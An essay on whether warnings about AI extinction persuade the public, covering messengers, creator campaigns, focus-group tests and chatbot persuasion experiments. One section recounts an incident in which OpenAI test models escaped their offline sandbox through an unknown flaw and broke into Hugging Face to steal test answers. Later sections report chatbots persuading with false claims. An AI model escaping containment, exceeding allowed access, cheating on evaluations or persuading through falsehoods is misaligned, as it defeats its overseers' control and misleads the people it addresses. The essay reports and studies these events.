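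The researchers had expected the message to work best on people who trusted climate scientists. Instead, it did more to correct the estimates of people who trusted them less, and of people on the political right. These people may have had more to learn, and people can learn what scientists think without agreeing with them. Similarly, a listener can accept that AI experts are worried without becoming worried.

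The participants were online volunteers, and 68% had degrees, so other groups might respond differently. Many had also heard about climate change for years, so the message confirmed something familiar. Its small effect on their belief is therefore weak evidence of how much a consensus could change people's belief in a claim they found outlandish.

For AI, campaigners would also need a consensus to report. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment that tested both strong and weaker agreement. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that 63% did, and the experiment used similar messages about genetically modified food. A survey of AI experts might well find a split like the one in the 63% message. Publishing it could reassure people who had assumed that nearly all experts were worried, and alarm people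 who had assumed that hardly any were.

Messengers from the audience's own side might do better than scientists. In a 2018 survey experiment, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs varied the party of the person who corrected misinformation about climate science. Estimates of scientific agreement improved most when the speaker was a Republican, whose party had mostly opposed climate policy. Republican listeners may have trusted a fellow Republican, but the speaker was also going against the party's interests, which would make the correction more credible to anyone. On either explanation, a politician known for defending AI companies would probably be more persuasive than a long-standing critic.

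### What have campaigners tried with AI?

In 2026 several groups were recruiting online creators to cover AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced creators, some of whom normally posted about romance novels or climate change. At least 60% of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that included jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make similar content and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

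Creators reach more people than ControlAI does through its own channel. ControlAI told the newspaper that all the videos on its YouTube channel had received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the educational show *SciShow* got 1.8 million, over 200 times as many as its own channel. But view counts don't measure whether viewers believed the warning more than they would have if they had heard it from ControlAI.

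Trained creators are also not independent messengers. If a dozen of them learn about AI from the same panels and papers, a viewer who follows three hears much the same warning three times. But they reach people who would otherwise never hear it. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI in relation to work and jobs.

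Payment gives audiences a reason to doubt an intermediary's benevolence. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes an offer to Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel. By her account, a lobbying organisation that would not name its funder offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. It had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused and made a video about the offer instead.

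According to the same commentary, a campaign called Protect What's Human has looked for teachers, parents, builders and veterans as messengers, while a group opposed to regulation has paid creators $5,000 each for optimistic posts. The author compares these efforts to the Four Minute Men, some 75,000 American volunteers who read out prepared speeches during the First World War. In the reliability model, 75,000 people reading one script count as one messenger. Viewers who learn about such deals have reason to discount unpaid creators too, because they can't easily tell who is paid.

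Religious and civic groups have mostly endorsed something milder than the extinction warning. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, trade unions and parents' groups, along with ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Ben Cumming of the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue that had Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". People so far apart politically are unlikely to be following one another's lead, so their agreement is a good sign that the declaration is not a partisan trick. But it is little evidence of how likely extinction is, because neither man has special knowledge of that. The newspaper notes that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

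Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public petition, links to a report about Pope Leo XIV, who warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical in May 2026. Many Catholics would trust the Pope's motives completely and think him competent to say what people owe one another. They have less reason to think he knows how likely AI is to kill everyone. Mercier doubts that religious leaders can move public opinion much, according to the introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview. If pollsters had asked Catholics and other people the same question before and after the encyclical, a larger change among Catholics would be evidence against Mercier's view.

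The open letters of 2023 had the most famous signatories and the most press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that they made the public more interested in regulating AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But searches measure curiosity better than belief, since someone who read about a letter and believed it might have had no reason to look anything up.

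### Does an intermediary lose trust by passing on the warning?

Under the reliability model, a doctor who gives the warning on her own authority risks losing her patients' trust. Patients who gave the danger a 1% chance would trust her far less afterwards, and might then doubt what she said about vaccines. But a patient who trusted her at 95% and already gave the danger a 30% chance would still trust her at 95%. Intermediaries therefore lose the most trust among people who think the danger is unlikely, who are also the people campaigners most need them to reach.

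Trusted intermediaries can protect themselves by reporting the warning without endorsing it. Sperber and colleagues make a similar point about ideas that everybody in a group shares. People who pass on such an idea use their authority to vouch that others accept it, not that it is true. A doctor who says that some prominent scientists fear extinction is telling the truth whether or not their fear is justified, so she has little to lose. But she also lends the warning little of her credibility.

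Hank Green, the science educator behind *SciShow*, has taken roughly this position. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who know this have no reason to think less of him for airing the warning, but they also have no reason to believe it because he aired it. His fans did turn on him in August 2026, but over his use of AI to research his videos, according to Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*.

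Experiments have mostly measured trust in experts who made unlikely claims themselves, so it is unclear how much trust a messenger loses by relaying one. An experiment could test this by showing followers of a popular creator one of three videos. The creator would endorse the extinction warning in the first, only report that some scientists had given it in the second, and talk about something else in the third. Before and after watching, followers would say how likely they think extinction is and how much they trust the creator on AI and on other subjects. Their answers would show how much the endorsement raised belief in the warning and lowered trust in the creator.

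## Do arguments and real incidents persuade where messengers fail?

A doctor who endorses an extinction warning is still asking her patients to take somebody's word for it. Arguments and events depend less on trust. A listener who sees why a claim follows from what he already believes doesn't need to trust the person who pointed it out. If something happens that he thought impossible, he has to change the beliefs he was using to judge the claim.

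### Why might reasons and events work better than names?

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that good arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. Such arguments led most people who discussed the Wason selection task in groups to give up their first answers.

Vigilance theorists expect argument to work best in conversation, because the listener can say which step he doubts and the speaker can respond. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction is that AI may become more capable than people, it may pursue goals that people don't share, and people may then be unable to stop it. Someone who accepts the first two steps may reject the third because he assumes that anybody could unplug the AI. A list of famous signatories doesn't answer that objection, but a friend can ask him how he would unplug a program that had copied itself onto other computers.

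Mass messages can't adjust to the listener as a conversation can. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 participants in which language models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. But a conversation does not always persuade much better than a single well-written message, so the facts a chatbot supplies may matter more than the chance to reply.

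An event can supply a missing step in an argument. Barbara persuaded Andy that Steve had a girlfriend by pointing to Steve's trips, which Andy had already noticed. Until recently, people who warned about AI had few such events to point to, because the danger they described lay in the future. Once an AI system has got around the people running it, listeners can no longer assume that this never happens.

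In the reliability model, one warning raises a listener's belief in the danger from 1% to roughly 8% and lowers trust in the messenger from 70% to 7%. If an incident had already raised that belief to 5%, the same warning would raise it to roughly 32%, and trust would fall from 70% to only 28%. But for an incident to raise belief from 1% to 5%, the listener has to think it about five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who thinks that careless companies would have such incidents either way has no reason to change his estimate.

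### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software. To find the limits of their abilities, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off safeguards that it normally uses with the public.

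The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service that let them install software, and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them without being told to. OpenAI concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and stopped it.

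The incident is strong evidence against the belief that AI systems stay where people put them. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because the models were trying to cheat on a test and people stopped them.

People who know the facts of an incident can disagree about what it means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it proved that companies working in secret could not make AI safe, and that every defender needed broad access to AI. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blames a chain of poor human decisions and rejects the idea of a rogue AI escaping. He wants people to treat AI as engineering rather than mythology.

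Dinesh can point to the safeguards that OpenAI left off, but his account may frighten rather than reassure a listener who expects companies to be just as careless with far more capable models.

Nearly everyone knows about the break-in only from what others have said, so they still have to trust somebody, but they have better grounds for trust than with most warnings about AI. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, and the company they attacked agree that it happened, and two outside organisations that study AI behaviour, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it. OpenAI also had obvious reasons not to admit that its models had hacked another company, although a suspicious listener might take the admission as a boast about their abilities.

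### Did the incident persuade people who doubted the messengers?

The most direct comparison between famous messengers and a real event comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, an American focus group firm. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting as they listen to a script. Engagious tested messages about AI risks on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August 2026.

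In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Most of them had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

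Vigilance theory would attribute the difference to the three men's motives. A break-in at another company is harder to dismiss as salesmanship than a warning from the head of an AI company. But the theory does not explain why liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the same three names, and Engagious does not report how much each group trusted them.

Engagious changed the script as well as the messengers between rounds. The new script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The admission may have weakened the objection that the warning came from films. Engagious also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them. The replacement argument, that AI is dehumanising, did better.

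Participants were not randomly assigned either, so those in August may simply have been easier to persuade than those in July. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores, so readers cannot judge how large the "sizable" effect was. It also calls the script it tested "pro-safety" and looks for a story that will win support for regulation, but does not say who paid for the work. Engagious tested an optimistic script arguing the other side too, but reports that its arguments were weak and that participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. Supporters of AI might have written a better script.

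The second script opened with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. This order fits Seismic's finding that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. It also means that any effect the script had can't be credited to the incident alone.

The most useful result for campaigners may be from the first round, in which participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People who reject the extinction warning may therefore still support some of the rules that its proponents want.

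The incident does not seem to have frightened the public by itself. In mid-August, about a month after the companies disclosed it, most of Engagious's participants still didn't know about it. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported on 27 October that fears of losing control of AI had suddenly become a national topic after the hack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and alarming estimates from other insiders. The hack may have made Coxon's warning easier to believe, or his resignation may have drawn the attention that the hack had not.

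### Does explaining the evidence work better than citing experts?

*Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025) compared the two approaches in a randomised experiment on a less outlandish claim, that rising seas will regularly flood Miami Beach. Some of the 1,435 participants read an article that quoted climate scientists and cited bodies such as NASA. Others read one that explained how scientists measure sea level and use climate models to forecast it. A control group read about the Nobel Prize.

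On a seven-point scale, the two climate articles raised acceptance of the claim by an average of 0.81 points compared with the control. The explanation raised it by 0.20 points more than the experts did, which implies gains of about 0.91 and 0.71 points. The explanation's advantage was 0.31 points among readers who had little trust in scientists, and it disappeared among those who trusted scientists a great deal.

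Giving reasons helped most where trust was lacking, as vigilance theorists would expect. Kim's analysis also suggests that readers of the explanation felt less strongly that someone was trying to manipulate them. That might matter for conservatives who disliked hearing from Musk, Altman and Amodei. But the explanation's advantage was small, and the article that relied on experts was still nearly four-fifths as effective. Readers also had to take the explanation partly on trust, since they could not inspect the tide gauges and satellites themselves.

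Neither approach increased support for climate policies. People can accept that they had too little evidence, or that a danger is greater than they thought, without changing their minds about what the government should do. A better argument that AI could cause extinction might therefore raise poll numbers without changing people's priorities.

### How much can one conversation change?

Chatbots let researchers test arguments in conversation with thousands of people. Many researchers had thought that facts could not change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue against people's conspiracy theories, and belief fell by about a fifth on average. The drop lasted for at least two months. Boissin and colleagues later also had a chatbot argue against people's conspiracy theories.

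Participants who were most invested in their theories resisted most, according to an analysis of the transcripts that Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Some called the chatbot naive and complained that it believed whatever official sources had written. They were judging its competence, as vigilance theorists would expect, and used that judgement to dismiss evidence they might otherwise have had to answer.

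Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further than an unrelated chat did. Champion debaters, who had prepared and could win cash bonuses, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

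AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An earlier experiment found that supplying information persuaded people better than the other strategies tested, such as storytelling.

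Conversation changed behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7p. Mercier expects reflective beliefs to have less effect on behaviour, but here the action was cheap, easy and directly relevant. It is also much easier to accept that a charity helps children than that AI could kill everyone.

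Most of the change faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. If talking about extinction works the same way, one good conversation would do little to keep someone worried until the next election.

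People also have to be willing to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The open conversation shifted opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point.

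This seems to support the view that people change their minds when given reasons, not when persuaded by stealth. But the experiment does not show that openness itself persuades, because the hidden persuader had to wait for its users to mention the policy and so may have given them far fewer arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. As with warnings about political bias, people were more careful once they knew the speaker's aims.

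Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of persuasive chatbots, because outside a study nobody has to sit through the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also sees strong effects in studies but no evidence of them elsewhere. Campaigners hoping to spread the extinction warning through chatbots would have the same problem, since people who find the warning absurd are unlikely to volunteer to discuss it for 15 minutes.

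### Do people accept only good arguments?

These experiments support Mercier's claim that arguments can change minds, and they are hard to reconcile with the view of critics such as Shieber that people mainly track status. They also cast some doubt on the theory's more optimistic claim, that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the total number of factual claims a persuader made, true or false, predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

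An earlier study that Hackenburg led, published in *Science* in 2025, raised the same problem. Nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political positions. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Hackenburg works, the training a model received after its basic training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

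In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's beliefs substantially, and the ones arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. People rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and came away from it trusting AI more.

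Some of the results fit the theory better. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that false theories need false claims to be convincing, so the true side has an advantage when both sides must be accurate, though participants could not enforce that rule themselves.

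Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may bypass people's vigilance altogether. In a person, fluent speech is usually a sign of knowledge, and patient help a sign of goodwill, but a chatbot produces both easily. It also has no visible stake in what people believe. Velez and colleagues' result is some evidence against this idea, because eight weeks with a fluent and helpful chatbot barely changed anyone's view of the policy. But the chatbot may not have had many chances to argue, so the result is not decisive.

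A simpler explanation is that people check arguments well only when they can check the facts, as in a logic puzzle. In a conversation about public policy, one side supplies most of the facts, and the other can accept a false statistic because it sounds plausible. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most people cannot inspect thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

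So the theory needs a more modest claim, that people accept arguments that fit what they know, from speakers they have no particular reason to suspect. If that is right, an argument about extinction that changes many minds is not necessarily sound, whether its conclusion is alarming or reassuring.

### Would a conversation about extinction work?

None of these experiments asked people to discuss human extinction. The studies on extinction used articles, headlines, short texts and a public event, and none randomly assigned people to argue the question with a person or a chatbot. Three differences make it risky to extend the results on conspiracies and policies to extinction.

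A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory can cite records of what happened, such as engineering reports on a building that collapsed. Extinction by AI is a forecast, and the available records, like those from Hugging Face about the break-in, concern much smaller events. A listener who accepts every fact about the break-in can still doubt that a more capable model would do anything worse than cheat on a harder test. The argument has to connect such incidents to extinction, and the people who know most about AI disagree about that connection.

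People would also find it harder to ignore the speaker's interests. A chatbot that warns of extinction is made by one of the companies whose motives about a quarter of Americans already doubt. People might find its warning more credible because it is about itself, or they might treat it as a stunt. A chatbot that argued against the danger would have an even clearer conflict of interest, though simply labeling a source as AI has made little difference on other subjects.

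Arguments might also weaken beliefs more easily than they strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made them less confident in their beliefs, for up to 21 days, but never more confident. If that holds for extinction, a conversation could make someone less sure that AI is harmless, but it could equally make someone else less sure that AI will kill everyone. A campaigner would see the first result as a success, but researchers would have to test both groups, with a chatbot arguing each side, to find out whether the arguments for the danger were any stronger than the arguments against it.
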